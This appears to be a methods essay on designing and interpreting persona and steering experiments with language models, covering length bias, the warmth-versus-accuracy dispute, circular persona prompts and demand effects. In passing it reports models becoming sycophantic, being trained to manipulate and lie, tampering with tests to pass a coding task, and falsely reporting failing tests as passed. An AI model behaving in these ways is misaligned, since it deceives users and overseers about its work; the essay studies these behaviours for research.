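In a persona experiment, the more basic problem is that the manipulation affects reply length, so controlling for length can bias the comparison, just as dropping participants who fail a manipulation check can. In *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) give the example of a civics class that is meant to increase voting and makes many students more interested in politics. If researchers control for political interest, they compare students who stayed uninterested despite the class with students who were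 uninterested without it. The first group is probably harder to persuade to vote, so an effective class could seem to reduce voting. Montgomery and colleagues found that 35 of 75 experimental articles in three leading political science journals controlled for something the treatment could have changed, or dropped data because of it.

The same mistake can make agreeableness appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose the researcher sends 400 messages to a neutral version and an agreeable one. Half contain obvious errors, which both versions correct 90% of the time, and half contain obscure ones, which both correct 60% of the time. Both versions therefore correct 75% of the errors overall, and neither agreeableness nor length affects the correction rate. The neutral version writes long replies only to the obscure errors. The agreeable version writes them to the obscure errors and to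 half of the obvious ones.

In short replies, both versions correct 90% of errors. In long replies, the neutral version corrects 120 of 200 obscure errors, or 60%. The agreeable version corrects the same 120 plus 90 of 100 obvious errors, which is 210 of 300, or 70%. Controlling for length in a regression would make agreeableness appear to increase corrections, even though the plain comparison correctly showed no effect.

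Comparing the two versions' replies to the *same* message solves this particular problem because the difficulty of the error is then the same. Ji and colleagues compared replies to the same request and found that roles raised the Qwen models' scores for expert depth by 0.965 points on a five-point scale. The gain was 0.459 among pairs in which the reply with the role was 0.8 to 1.2 times as long as the one without, and 0.357 when estimated by a regression on the difference in length.

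Both of the smaller figures are imperfect estimates of the effect without length bias. The matched pairs come from the unusual requests for which the role barely changed the length of the reply. The regression assumes that nothing else about the replies affects both length and depth, but a model that thinks of an important complication will write a longer and deeper answer. Ji and colleagues therefore call length a mediator, a step through which the role has its effect, rather than a confound. The role's effect on replies is 0.965 points, and would be an estimated 0.357 points if the role couldn't change their length. The 0.357 figure is the relevant one if the researcher suspects that the judge rewards length for its own sake.

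Regression also fails when the two versions' lengths hardly overlap. If one version never writes fewer than 300 words and the other never more than 100, there are no replies of equal length to compare, and the regression has to extrapolate. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises this problem about a model whose replies had grown by an average of 1,883 characters in training, and suggests prompting the models for shorter or longer answers in such cases. This would produce the missing conditions of the two-by-two design. A researcher who can still run her models should do this. If she has only the old data, she can report the adjusted estimate next to the unadjusted one, with the distribution of lengths in each condition, so readers can see how much the adjustment depends on extrapolation.

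## A worked case: whether warmth makes models less accurate

The dispute over whether warmth makes language models less accurate centres on a missing condition. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models to write more warmly and found that they made more factual errors. They reported this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature* in April. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) replied in October, in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, that models lose about as much accuracy when they are trained on the same kind of conversations without added warmth.

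### The warm models

Ibrahim and colleagues define a model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer positive intent, by signalling trustworthiness, friendliness and sociability. On this definition, a model can be warm without agreeing with the user.

The researchers took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies and drawn equally from six types, such as factual questions, requests for advice and refusals. GPT-4o rewrote every reply to sound warmer, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts. The researchers compared 50 rewrites with the originals, then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the rewrites. They tested each model after two passes through the data.

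The manipulation check was a score called SocioT Warmth, which uses a small model, GPT-2, to calculate how much more likely a text is after words like "My friend said" than after words like "The stranger said". The scores of all five models rose steeply during the first two passes and then levelled off. The published version adds human ratings, in which people also rated the fine-tuned models as warmer.

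The human ratings matter because SocioT may partly measure length. Shi and colleagues had people rate the empathy of different replies to the same question. When one reply was empathetic and the other short and neutral, SocioT ranked the two as people did only 12% of the time. It scored "Just OK." at 0.187 and a two-sentence expression of sympathy at 0.091. The warm models wrote shorter replies than the originals, which could have raised their SocioT scores. Empathy isn't quite the same as warmth, but the human ratings are clearly the better evidence that the manipulation worked.

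### How many more errors they made

The researchers used 500 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medicine), and 125 about conspiracy theories, which they call Disinfo. The models answered in their own words and GPT-4o graded the answers. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. Warmth training raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase, estimated by regression, was 7.43 points.

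Some versions of the questions also expressed sadness or a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. The gap in error rate between warm and original models was 11.9 points when the user was sad and 11.0 when the user stated a false belief. But the second figure includes errors the warm models would have made anyway. In the same analysis, the gap was 7.6 points when the user stated no belief, so the false belief added about 3.4 points, which is the better estimate of how much warmth training increased sycophancy.

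These averages hide large differences between models. An earlier version of the paper, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, lists the accuracy each model lost, in percentage points averaged over the tasks:

| Model | Plain question | False belief | Sadness | Sadness and false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
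| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 9.7 | 13.2 | 20.8 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 6.9 |

Sadness made the accuracy loss much larger in three models but smaller in Mistral Small and GPT-4o. The abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points describes the worst cases rather than the average.

### The rival explanations and their controls

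Ibrahim and colleagues tested five other explanations for the errors:

| Rival explanation | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The models lost general ability | MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (maths) | Little change, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU |
| The models refuse less | Harmful requests from AdvBench | Similar refusal rates |
| Warm replies are shorter | Regression on length | The effect fell from 7.43 to 6.99 points |
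| Any fine-tuning does this | Three models trained on cold rewrites | Errors changed by between +3 and −13 points |
| The effect is specific to fine-tuning | System prompts asking for warmth | Smaller and less consistent losses |

The benchmark results make a broad loss of knowledge or reasoning unlikely in four of the models. However, MMLU is multiple-choice, whereas the main tasks required answers in the model's own words. GSM8K also requires written answers, but it tests arithmetic. A warm model might still have become worse at recalling facts in conversation. Asking the MedQA questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form would test this.

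The AdvBench results show only that the models still refuse harmful requests. On ordinary medical questions, the preprint reports that the original Llama 70B refused 633 of about 14,000 MedQA prompts, while the warm version refused 50. The researchers dropped refusals from every task except Disinfo, which creates the same problem as discarding replies that break character. If the original model refused mainly the questions it would have got wrong, dropping those refusals made it look more accurate.

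This can't explain the whole result. Even if the warm Llama 70B got all 583 of the extra questions wrong, that would add about 4 points to its MedQA error rate. Mistral Small refused more often after warmth training, yet it lost more accuracy on plain questions than any other model.

**Length.** Warm replies averaged 734 characters and the original models' replies 877. Each extra 100 characters was associated with 0.32 points fewer errors, so the 143-character difference predicts about 0.46 points more errors in the warm replies, close to the reduction in the table. But the manipulation changed the length, so the adjusted figure could be biased. Total length also doesn't show how much of a reply is reassurance rather than an answer. The grader accepted a reply if any part of it matched the correct answer, so replies with less factual text had fewer chances to be marked correct.

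The strongest control tests whether fine-tuning itself makes models less accurate. GPT-4o removed the warmth from the rewritten conversations and made them direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on these cold conversations. The cold versions of Qwen and GPT-4o performed about as well as the originals, and the cold Llama improved, so fine-tuning on these conversations doesn't always make a model less accurate.

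However, the cold models can't show how training affects accuracy when the tone stays the same. A direct, concise style may help with factual questions, which would hide damage from the training. The cold GPT-4o also had a lower learning rate multiplier than the warm one (0.1 instead of 0.25), so it may have changed less.

The published version is more cautious here than the preprint, which had only two cold models and concluded that the losses "specifically stem from warmth transformation". With GPT-4o added, cold models made significantly fewer errors than warm ones in 79% of conditions, down from about 90%. The *Nature* paper also acknowledges that warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth, and says that changes related to warmth "probably" caused the losses. Its introduction is less careful. So is the authors' public summary, the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language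 models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), which treats the cold models as evidence that warmth specifically causes the losses.

In the preprint, a warm system prompt lowered Qwen 32B's accuracy by 4.1 points on plain questions and by 9.3 points when the user stated a false belief, so Qwen can lose accuracy without fine-tuning. But the same prompt raised Llama 70B's accuracy on plain questions by 4.4 points. The prompt also shared much of its wording with the rewriting instructions, including a request to validate the user's feelings. That request could have caused the errors under both prompting and fine-tuning.

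### Training without a change of tone

Shi and colleagues added the missing control, a model trained on the unaltered conversations. They rebuilt the dataset at a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and made three versions of it. The "no-tone" version kept ChatGPT's replies, the warm version rewrote them all warmly, and the "adaptive" version matched the tone to the request (for example, direct for facts, firm for corrections and warm for personal problems). They fine-tuned three models on each version: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model based on Qwen3 8B.

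The table shows how many percentage points the scores moved from those of the untrained models. MASK, the source of the original study's Disinfo questions, tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

| Benchmark | Llama, no-tone | Llama, warm | Qwen3, no-tone | Qwen3, warm | DeepSeek, no-tone | DeepSeek, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
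| MASK | −16 | −8 | +32 | +34 | −26 | −11 |
| TriviaQA | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| MedQA | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |
| GSM8K | −14 | +2 | +1 | −3 | −27 | −23 |

The warm version scored higher than the no-tone version in nine of these 15 comparisons, lower in five and the same in one. An LLM judge rated the warm models' counselling replies 1.0 to 1.3 points more empathetic than the no-tone models' on a five-point scale, so the manipulation wasn't too weak to matter. In these models, training on the conversations was enough to reduce accuracy, and adding warmth made no consistent difference.

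Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to distribution shift, meaning that the training conversations were too unlike the benchmark questions. They therefore built a second dataset of 4,803 examples, mostly from training questions for the benchmarks or similar tasks. After warm training on these, Llama lost one point on GSM8K and nothing on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA or MedQA. This fits their explanation, but the new dataset was also less than a third of the size and gave the models practice on the kinds of question in the tests, and either difference could also have reduced the losses.

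The same experiment also contains evidence against warmth. On MASK, the warm models lost 23, 9 and 13 points, and scored 15, 29 and 7 points below the adaptive models trained on the same questions. But the adaptive data included firm corrections of users' mistakes, so the adaptive models may have scored higher because they were trained to disagree rather than because they were less warm.

Warmth also reduced accuracy in some tests without these datasets. Under the original study's warm system prompt, Llama 8B's accuracy fell from 74% to 58% on TruthfulQA and from 55% to 43% on MedQA. Another prompt, asking for extreme empathy, made its counselling replies about as empathetic (4.69 against 4.67 out of 5), but accuracy fell only to 68% and 52%. The difference between the two prompts must therefore come from something other than the amount of warmth. Comparing them with the baseline also exaggerates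 how much each prompt reduced accuracy, because the baseline prompt told the model to focus on accuracy.

In a single preliminary run, Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen2.5 7B mainly for empathy. Its scores on TriviaQA and MASK each fell by about 6 points, while its maths score didn't change. The title of their paper is therefore too strong. Their no-tone models show that accuracy can fall without warmth, but their other results suggest that some ways of inducing warmth reduce accuracy.

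### How far the two studies are comparable

| | Original study | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,617, used twice | 15,870, used once at double the learning rate |
| Models | Five, from 8B to GPT-4o | Three 8B models |
| Control for fine-tuning | Cold rewrites, in the three largest models | Unchanged replies, in all three models |
| Factual questions | Answers in the model's own words | Multiple choice or exact match for most |
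| Sycophancy test | False factual beliefs | Opinions |

Llama 3.1 8B is the only model that both studies fine-tuned, and it had no cold version. It was also the model that lost 8.6 points on MMLU in the original study. Small models may lose accuracy after almost any fine-tuning, and larger ones only when the training data have certain features.

Multiple-choice questions leave a model little room to hedge or humour the user. The original study found almost no loss of accuracy on its own multiple-choice test, except with Llama 8B, so the reply's tests may have missed the kind of error that warmth causes.

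Differences in format also make the maths scores hard to interpret. The untrained Llama 8B scored 77% on GSM8K in the original study and 39% in the reply. Ibrahim and colleagues asked it to reason step by step, whereas the reply's baseline prompt asked for a direct and concise answer. No-tone training lowered Llama's score by 14 points, but some of that drop may reflect a change in how it set out its answers rather than in its ability to do maths.

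The reply's sycophancy test couldn't have detected much of an increase in Llama, which already sided with the user's opinion 96% of the time. Agreeing with opinions may also be a different behaviour from accepting false facts. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) built a steering vector for each behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B. The opinion vector changed agreement with opinions by 59 points, but the factual vector changed it by only 19. In Gemma 3 12B, the two vectors were closely aligned and worked about equally well on both behaviours.

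Shi and colleagues did test emotional messages, but without false beliefs and only on untrained models and models trained on the smaller dataset. Emotional wording lowered the untrained Llama's TriviaQA score by 4 points and the warm-trained Llama's by 5. The one-point difference is little sign of the extra vulnerability that the original study found, but they did not run this test on a no-tone model.

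### What the cold models imply

The original cold models are a problem for the reply's explanation. Suppose that a model's change in accuracy is the sum of an effect of training on the conversations, *d*, and an effect of the style of the replies, *w* for warm and *c* for cold. On plain questions, the preprint's figures for Llama 70B give:

d + w = −4.8

d + c = +7.1

The cold style therefore did 11.9 points better than the warm style, whatever the value of *d*. If the conversations caused the warm model's whole loss, then *w* is zero, *d* is −4.8 and the cold style raised accuracy by 11.9 points. For Qwen 32B, the sums are −9.7 and −1.2, so on the same assumption the cold style recovered 8.5 of the 9.7 points lost in training.

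Training on 1,617 conversations probably did little damage to models as large as Qwen and GPT-4o, and the warm rewrites probably caused most of their loss of accuracy. The cold style could have offset damage from the training, because a concise style suits factual questions. But it would have had to cancel most of the damage in Qwen, and apparently in GPT-4o too, which would be quite a coincidence.

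Both sets of results can therefore be right. Training on ten times as many conversations may damage small models so much that tone hardly matters, while training on fewer may make larger models less accurate only when the replies are warm. Warmth may also reduce accuracy mainly when models answer in their own words. Neither study shows how much accuracy the original five models would have lost without a change of tone.

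To test whether warmth makes models less accurate, a researcher could train the same models on four versions of the same 1,617 conversations: one with ChatGPT's replies, one with GPT-4o paraphrases that keep the tone, one with warm rewrites and one with cold rewrites. The paraphrases are necessary because the warm replies have been rewritten as well as changed in tone. She would use identical settings, repeat each training run several times, and ask the original study's questions with and without expressions of sadness and false beliefs.

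On plain questions, Llama 70B was right about 78% of the time before training, 74% after warm training and 85% after cold training. If the model trained on paraphrases also scored 74%, the conversations or the training process would explain the warm model's drop in accuracy. If it scored 78%, the warm rewriting would explain the drop. If it scored 76%, half the drop would come from the warm rewriting and half from the conversations or the training process. Repeating the experiment with Llama 8B and with all 15,870 conversations would show whether model size or the amount of training accounts for the disagreement.

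### Whether the rewrites also taught agreement

Even if training on the warm rewrites clearly made models less accurate, that wouldn't show that warmth itself was responsible. The rewriting prompt asked GPT-4o to write like the user's closest and most supportive friend, to offer reassurance and to validate the user's feelings. A model trained on thousands of such replies could learn to accept users' false claims as well as validate their feelings, although validating feelings doesn't require that.

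The researchers' check of 50 rewrites can't rule this out. Even if all 50 preserved the facts, up to 6% of the 3,667 rewrites, or about 220, could plausibly have changed them. A rewrite can also keep every fact but turn "No, that's wrong" into "I can see why you'd think that". Training on GPT-4o's rewrites would then have taught the models to soften corrections as well as to sound friendly.

Some of the warm models' replies look more like hedging than agreement. When asked whether Denver airport hides a secret headquarters, the warm Llama 8B replied that there was no official confirmation and encouraged the user to "keep exploring". The grading instructions covered replies that matched the right answer, matched the wrong one or contradicted the right one, but had no category for replies that avoided the question. The error rates therefore don't distinguish warm models' replies that endorsed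 a falsehood from those that only failed to reject it.

Agreement may be hard to separate from warmth. Using Ibrahim and colleagues' definition of warmth, *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) found that steering a model away from sycophancy also made it much less warm. Steering towards warmth at the same time didn't prevent this, even with the sycophancy component removed from the warmth vector. Warm rewrites might therefore make a model more agreeable even if none of them endorses a mistake. But the vectors could also overlap because the texts used to build them mixed the two traits.

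Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, which would also test their explanation. A researcher could measure how often and how firmly the warm, cold and unchanged replies contradict the user, then make a second warm dataset that keeps every contradiction as direct as in the original reply. People would check that it sounds as warm as the first. If the model trained on it lost no accuracy, softened corrections would be the likely cause of the original losses. If it lost just as much, the evidence that warmth itself reduces accuracy would be much stronger.

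## When the persona prompt already contains the result

To produce the warm rewrites, the researchers asked GPT-4o to validate users' feelings, which is close to asking for the agreement they later measured. Some persona prompts explicitly include the outcome being measured. In one condition of *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) told Llama 3.3 70B that it was deeply Machiavellian and that "you manipulate others for personal gain". They gave it 12 situations, such as a chance to take credit for a team's work, and scored its choices from 1 to 5, where 5 was the most antisocial. It averaged 4.83, compared with 1.38 without the prompt.

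An experiment is circular when the persona prompt names the behaviour that the researcher then measures. The score of 4.83 shows that the model followed its instructions, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a Machiavellian trait links manipulative behaviour to anything else the model does.

A demand effect occurs when the subject works out what the experiment is about and supplies the expected answer, which can happen without any such overlap in wording. The psychologist Martin Orne called the cues that reveal an experiment's purpose demand characteristics. They may matter less in people than psychologists once feared. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test with over 12,000 participants in which telling people the hypothesis didn't change the treatment effects.

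Language models are probably more exposed, because their training text describes famous experiments along with the results. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, discuss a study in which GPT-4 scored as highly anxious on a questionnaire after reading about a traumatic event. Clinical textbooks and patients' accounts describe how people answer such questions after a trauma, and GPT-4 could have extrapolated its answers from these texts without any process that resembles anxiety. Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that used psychiatric terms for a machine or induced a comparable state in one, and none had ruled this out.

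Models also respond to expectations that the prompt only implies. In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) measured the Dark Triad traits in seven models: narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a disposition to manipulate people strategically). When the prompt said that the answers would decide a job application at a psychological treatment centre, most models gave less narcissistic and Machiavellian answers. When the job was to lead a restructuring that would hurt employees, most gave more narcissistic and Machiavellian answers, though neither prompt said how to answer. When a third prompt explicitly asked for "a ruthless strategic profile", scores for these two traits rose by more than 70 percentage points in most models. The job descriptions had much smaller effects than this explicit request, but they could still produce a publishable difference.

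### Auditing the overlap

A researcher can find most circularity by reading her own materials. She writes each phrase of the manipulation next to each outcome item and its scoring rule, and asks two people who haven't seen the results to rate the overlap. For a steering vector or a fine-tuned model, she does this with the contrasting prompts or the training examples. These are some cases from published experiments and from the Sydney experiment:

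| Phrase in the manipulation | Outcome | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| "you manipulate others for personal gain" | Exploiting a colleague's error | Names the outcome |
| "comfortable disagreeing with others" | Contradicting a unanimous group | Names the outcome |
| "harsh" | Correcting a user's mistake | Suggests the outcome |
| An executive who defends high drug prices | Agreeing with opinions on healthcare | Supplies an opinion on the topic |
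| "warm" | Choosing a certain gain over a gamble | Little or none |

A researcher can report the effect separately for questions that overlap with the persona prompt and those that don't. Suppose a persona changes the answers to 8 overlapping questions by 40 percentage points and the answers to 12 others by 5. The average change over all 20 is 19 points, but only the 5-point change is evidence of an effect beyond the instruction. The researcher can also delete the overlapping phrases from the prompt and rerun the experiment.

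Schulz and Scheuber propose a check for expectations that no single phrase reveals. Independent models read the manipulation and forecast its result, both for a person who has read it and for a model. If they forecast the difference correctly, the result can't distinguish a shared psychological process from a continuation of familiar text. A correct forecast doesn't make the result false, since a good theory also makes results predictable. A stable result that the models fail to forecast is more interesting.

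### Agreeableness and sycophancy in 13 models

In the 9 of 13 models where Shah and colleagues found more sycophancy in more agreeable personas, personas above the median for agreeableness scored 0.46 to 1.28 standard deviations higher on sycophancy than those below it. (The abstract gives a maximum of 2.33, for SmolLM3 3B, but the detailed results give 0.46 for that model.) The raw differences are small, between 2.4 and 8.2 points on a scale of 0 to 100. In OLMo 3 7B, which had the largest difference in standard deviations, the score rose from 3.2 to 9.0.

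Of the four exceptions, Qwen 3 0.6B endorsed every opinion with every persona, so its endorsement rate could not rise with agreeableness. In the other three, Gemma 3 1B, Yi 6B and GPT-OSS 20B, the more agreeable personas endorsed opinions slightly less often. GPT-OSS was the largest model and had the strongest negative correlation, −0.48, so the finding may not extend to larger models.

The persona descriptions are less circular than Berg and Lulla's prompt, because they had no agreeableness labels and the published examples don't tell the model to agree with anyone. One agreeable persona is a therapist who helps victims of domestic abuse, and one disagreeable persona is a private equity partner who strips the assets of struggling firms.

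The overlap is in the agreeableness score, for which the researchers chose four facets they considered relevant to sycophancy. One was cooperation, which they define as a preference for avoiding conflict, and which is close to sycophancy itself. Recalculating the correlations without cooperation would show how much it contributes.

The personas also come with opinions. The outcome messages covered topics such as wealth, healthcare and mental health treatment, and typically ended with "Don't you agree?". In one, the user said schools should abolish grades because learning should be about personal growth. The therapist might endorse that and the private equity partner might reject it because of their respective outlooks. The models had to begin their answers with a form of "agree" or "disagree", so a persona couldn't sympathise with a user without taking a side.

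Pairing each opinion with its opposite would distinguish a persona that has a view from one that agrees with whoever is speaking. The first might endorse abolishing grades 80% of the time and keeping them 20% of the time, while the second might endorse each 70% of the time.

This may also help explain why an agreeable persona barely changed how often models switched sides in Han and colleagues' test, since the persona's opinions would affect both answers.

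### Training a dark personality

In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested whether a narrow manipulation also changes behaviour it doesn't mention. They fine-tuned seven models on questionnaire items for one trait at a time, answered as an extreme scorer would. The smallest set had 36 items. Half the answers were "strongly agree" and half "strongly disagree", so the models couldn't learn simply to agree. They then tested the models with a different Dark Triad questionnaire, moral dilemmas and a game that rewards lying, and compared the results with those of 318 people.

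The models trained on all three traits endorsed more harm. Endorsement rose from 50% to 72% in dilemmas where the harm achieves a greater good, and from 22% to 44% in dilemmas where it achieves too little to justify the harm. The models also lied in 48% of the trials where lying was advantageous, up from 34%.

Part of this change could come from damage to the models rather than a darker persona. The researchers report that the fine-tuned models had become less generally usable, and a model that picks between two options at random would also move from 22% or 34% towards 50%. Random choice can't explain the rise from 50% to 72%, so that result is the most convincing of the three.

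The training data also contained material about the outcomes. Models trained on the Machiavellian set learned to reject the statement "There is no excuse for lying to someone else" and to say that they would cheat if they were unlikely to get caught. However, the narcissism items were mostly about leadership, admiration and self-regard, and the narcissistic models lied the most, in 54% of trials. If the models had only been applying the items about lying, the Machiavellian models should have lied the most. The training materials also included a system prompt describing the model as one that simulates personality profiles for psychological study, which is an obvious demand cue.

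The manipulation was much less specific than its labels suggest. The table shows how far each kind of training moved each trait from the untrained models' average, on a five-point scale:

| Trained towards | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | +1.49 | +0.95 | +1.70 |
| Narcissism | +1.08 | +1.04 | +1.20 |
| Psychopathy | +1.23 | +0.79 | +1.42 |

Psychopathy scores rose the most whichever trait the training targeted. Machiavellianism and narcissism scores each rose most under their own training, so the labels do distinguish the personas to some extent, but a generally nasty character would produce much the same table.

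The match with people is also loose. Lulla and colleagues point out that lying was associated with narcissism in both people and models, but the pattern in people was weak. Their statistical model of narcissism in people predicted new cases slightly worse than guessing the average would have (a cross-validated R² of −0.09).

### Why a split is better evidence

Transfer to untrained tasks rules out memorised answers, but the behaviour of a model that has learned to play a villain will transfer too. A villain should behave badly in every way, so the result is informative only if just some of the expected behaviours change.

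Suppose a villain role has a 90% chance of raising both exploitation and deception, and a 10% chance of raising only one. If the two are separate dispositions, the chances might be 30% for both and 70% for only one. Finding that both rose would then triple the odds of a villain role over separate dispositions, while finding that only one rose would divide those odds by seven.

Berg and Lulla found a split of this kind by steering instead of prompting. They had Llama answer 140 questionnaire items as a dark character and as a kind one, then used a sparse autoencoder to find features that distinguished the two sets of answers. Strengthening three of these features raised the average score on the 12 situations from 1.38 to 2.15. The scores for reporting a colleague's error for personal advantage and for claiming credit for a team's work both rose from 2 to 4. The scores for letting a colleague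 take the blame and for hiding a car's defect from a buyer both stayed at 1. The dark character's prompt had mentioned both exploiting and deceiving people, so its wording can't explain why only exploitation rose.

A split between measures is informative only if the measure that stayed flat could have changed. Berg and Lulla also used a game in which the model could mislead a trusting partner about payoffs. The model gave the same answers in every condition, even under the Machiavellian prompt, and its answer still didn't change when Berg and Lulla swapped the payoffs of the two options. It apparently recommended one option regardless of the payoff, so the game couldn't have detected more lying.

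The blame and car questions are better evidence. An average of 4.83 over 12 questions means a total of 58 out of 60, so the prompted model must have scored at least 3 on every question, assuming it answered all 12. The scores on those two questions could therefore change, but steering didn't change them. Two questions are very few, though, and the split depends on how the researchers sorted the situations. The score for letting a beneficial misunderstanding persist rose from 2.0 to 3.6, and they classed this as exploitation, though many people would call it deception.

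### Naming the experiment

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested demand effects directly in 41,904 trials. Each prompt either named the classic psychology experiment behind the task or presented the task as routine. The task was either the textbook version or one with invented content, and the model had no persona, an agreeable one or a disagreeable one.

In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, people judge which line matches another after several actors have all given the same wrong answer. About a third of real participants go along with the group. In a framing experiment, people tend to prefer a certain outcome when the options describe gains and a gamble when they describe losses. These are the results for gpt-oss-120B without a persona:

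| Measure | Purpose concealed | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity, textbook lines | 0% | 83.3% |
| Conformity, invented symbols | 0% | 39.2% |
| Framing effect, textbook scenario | 2 points | 62 points |
| Framing effect, invented scenario | 2 points | 79 points |

When gpt-oss conformed, it often stated the correct answer and then overrode it to follow the group. That looks like a demand effect, although the model could also have read the word "conformity" in the label "Asch conformity experiment" as an instruction. Giving a task the wrong label would help separate these explanations, but Bose hasn't yet run that test. Naming the experiment also didn't always produce the expected behaviour. Two Llama models almost never conformed, with or without the name, and gpt-oss showed no sunk-cost effect (continuing a failing project because of what it has already cost) under any label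 or persona.

The agreeableness manipulation was one sentence. The agreeable version was "warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly", and the disagreeable version was "skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others". Both come close to stating what the model should do when a group is wrong. Bose acknowledges this and treats the results as effects of these sentences rather than of agreeableness.

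The two threats can combine, as they did with Llama 3.3 70B. The model conformed 0.4% of the time when the prompt only named the experiment, and 46.2% when the prompt also described the model as agreeable. A researcher who had run only those two conditions would have reported that agreeableness causes conformity. But when invented symbols replaced the lines, conformity under the second prompt fell to 3.8%, so the effect depended heavily on the textbook version of the task.

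In another test, a peer asked the model for a favour that required it to give something up, sometimes after helping the model first. The persona had already determined the outcome, so the agreeable model complied every time and the disagreeable model almost never did, whether or not the peer had helped.

The disagreeable sentence mentions neither gambles nor risk, so its effect is harder to predict from the prompt. When the experiment was named, this sentence reversed the framing effect to −32 points on the textbook scenario and −46 on the invented one. Perhaps a sceptical character resists the expected result of the named study, which would be a demand effect in reverse.

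### Comparison vectors

Steering avoids naming the outcome in the prompt, but adding almost any vector disturbs a model. In Berg and Lulla's experiment, steering towards the dark features raised endorsement of unjustified harm from 20% to 48%, but steering away from them also raised it, to 40%. Berg and Lulla didn't steer with random features for comparison, so some of the increase may come from the disturbance.

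*Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, November 2026) handles this much better. The study tested whether models reward hack, or cheat on a test instead of solving the task, when a task is going badly. Its vector was built from 1,774 short stories in which an everyday job, such as tuning a piano, goes well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating, and the writing instructions forbade emotional words and any statement of how the job was going.

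They then gave Qwen3.6 27B a coding task whose tests contradicted each other, so that it could pass only by tampering with them. They subtracted several vectors at the same strength:

| Vector subtracted | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Random direction | No change |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task is impossible | 80% |
| Task is hard but progressing | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task is going badly | 39% |

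The random vector shows that disturbance alone doesn't stop the cheating. But subtracting nostalgia, which should be irrelevant, still lowered the cheating rate by 14 points, so a researcher with only a random control would have credited the whole 58-point drop to the target. The fairest estimate of the target's specific effect is its 25-point advantage over desperation, the closest alternative. That advantage held only when the vectors were subtracted. On a second task, where Qwen cheated 41% of the time, adding the target vector raised the rate to 87% and adding desperation raised it to 83%.

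The transcripts also affect how to interpret the 39%. The steered model still recognised that the tests were impossible to pass. In the runs without cheating, it kept submitting honest fixes until it reached the submission limit, whereas adding the vector made it abandon honest fixes sooner. Steering therefore changed how long the model persisted rather than how it judged the task. Some of the runs without cheating might have ended in cheating if the limit had been higher, so "slower to give up" describes the finding better than "more honest".

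At twice the strength, cheating fell to zero, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that a failing test had passed. The cheating rate alone would have made this look like the best setting.

The effect also varied between models. Subtracting the vector reduced cheating from 18.7% to 4.0% in GPT-OSS 20B and from 42% to 20% in Gemma 4 31B. Steering Gemma had no effect on another task, where the instructions left it unclear whether the shortcut was forbidden.

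### Designing the experiment to avoid both threats

Trait descriptions should leave out the behaviour under test. For the Sydney experiment, the agreeable persona could be someone who trusts strangers, forgives easily and notices when others are sad, with nothing about arguing, criticising or correcting. The opposite persona would be suspicious, unforgiving and indifferent to other people's moods. These prompts may be weaker than "kind" and "harsh", so the researcher has to repeat the manipulation checks. Replacing the adjectives with an occupation or a life story is riskier, because the model may infer opinions from those details.

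The prompt should also conceal the study's purpose by avoiding words such as "study", "personality" and "assessment", and the message about Sydney should look like an ordinary request. Researchers often ask human participants afterwards what they thought the study was about. They can ask a model the same question in a copy of the conversation. If the model often guesses correctly, they should rewrite the materials rather than drop the conversations in which it did.

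She can also measure how much a demand cue could change the result. In one extra condition she tells both versions that agreeable assistants usually correct fewer errors, and in another that they correct more. If the gap between the versions is 18 points without a cue, 19 with the first and 17 with the second, such expectations probably explain little of it. If the second cue reverses the gap, they could explain all of it.

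Tuning a manipulation on the outcomes used to test it creates a subtler overlap. Berg and Lulla chose the number of features and the steering strength partly by their effect on the 12 situations they later reported, which favours settings that happen to score well there. It is safer to tune the manipulation on one set of tasks and test it on a held-out set, preferably written by a different author. The held-out set should include behaviours that the theory predicts will stay the same, and there should be evidence that a stronger manipulation can change them.

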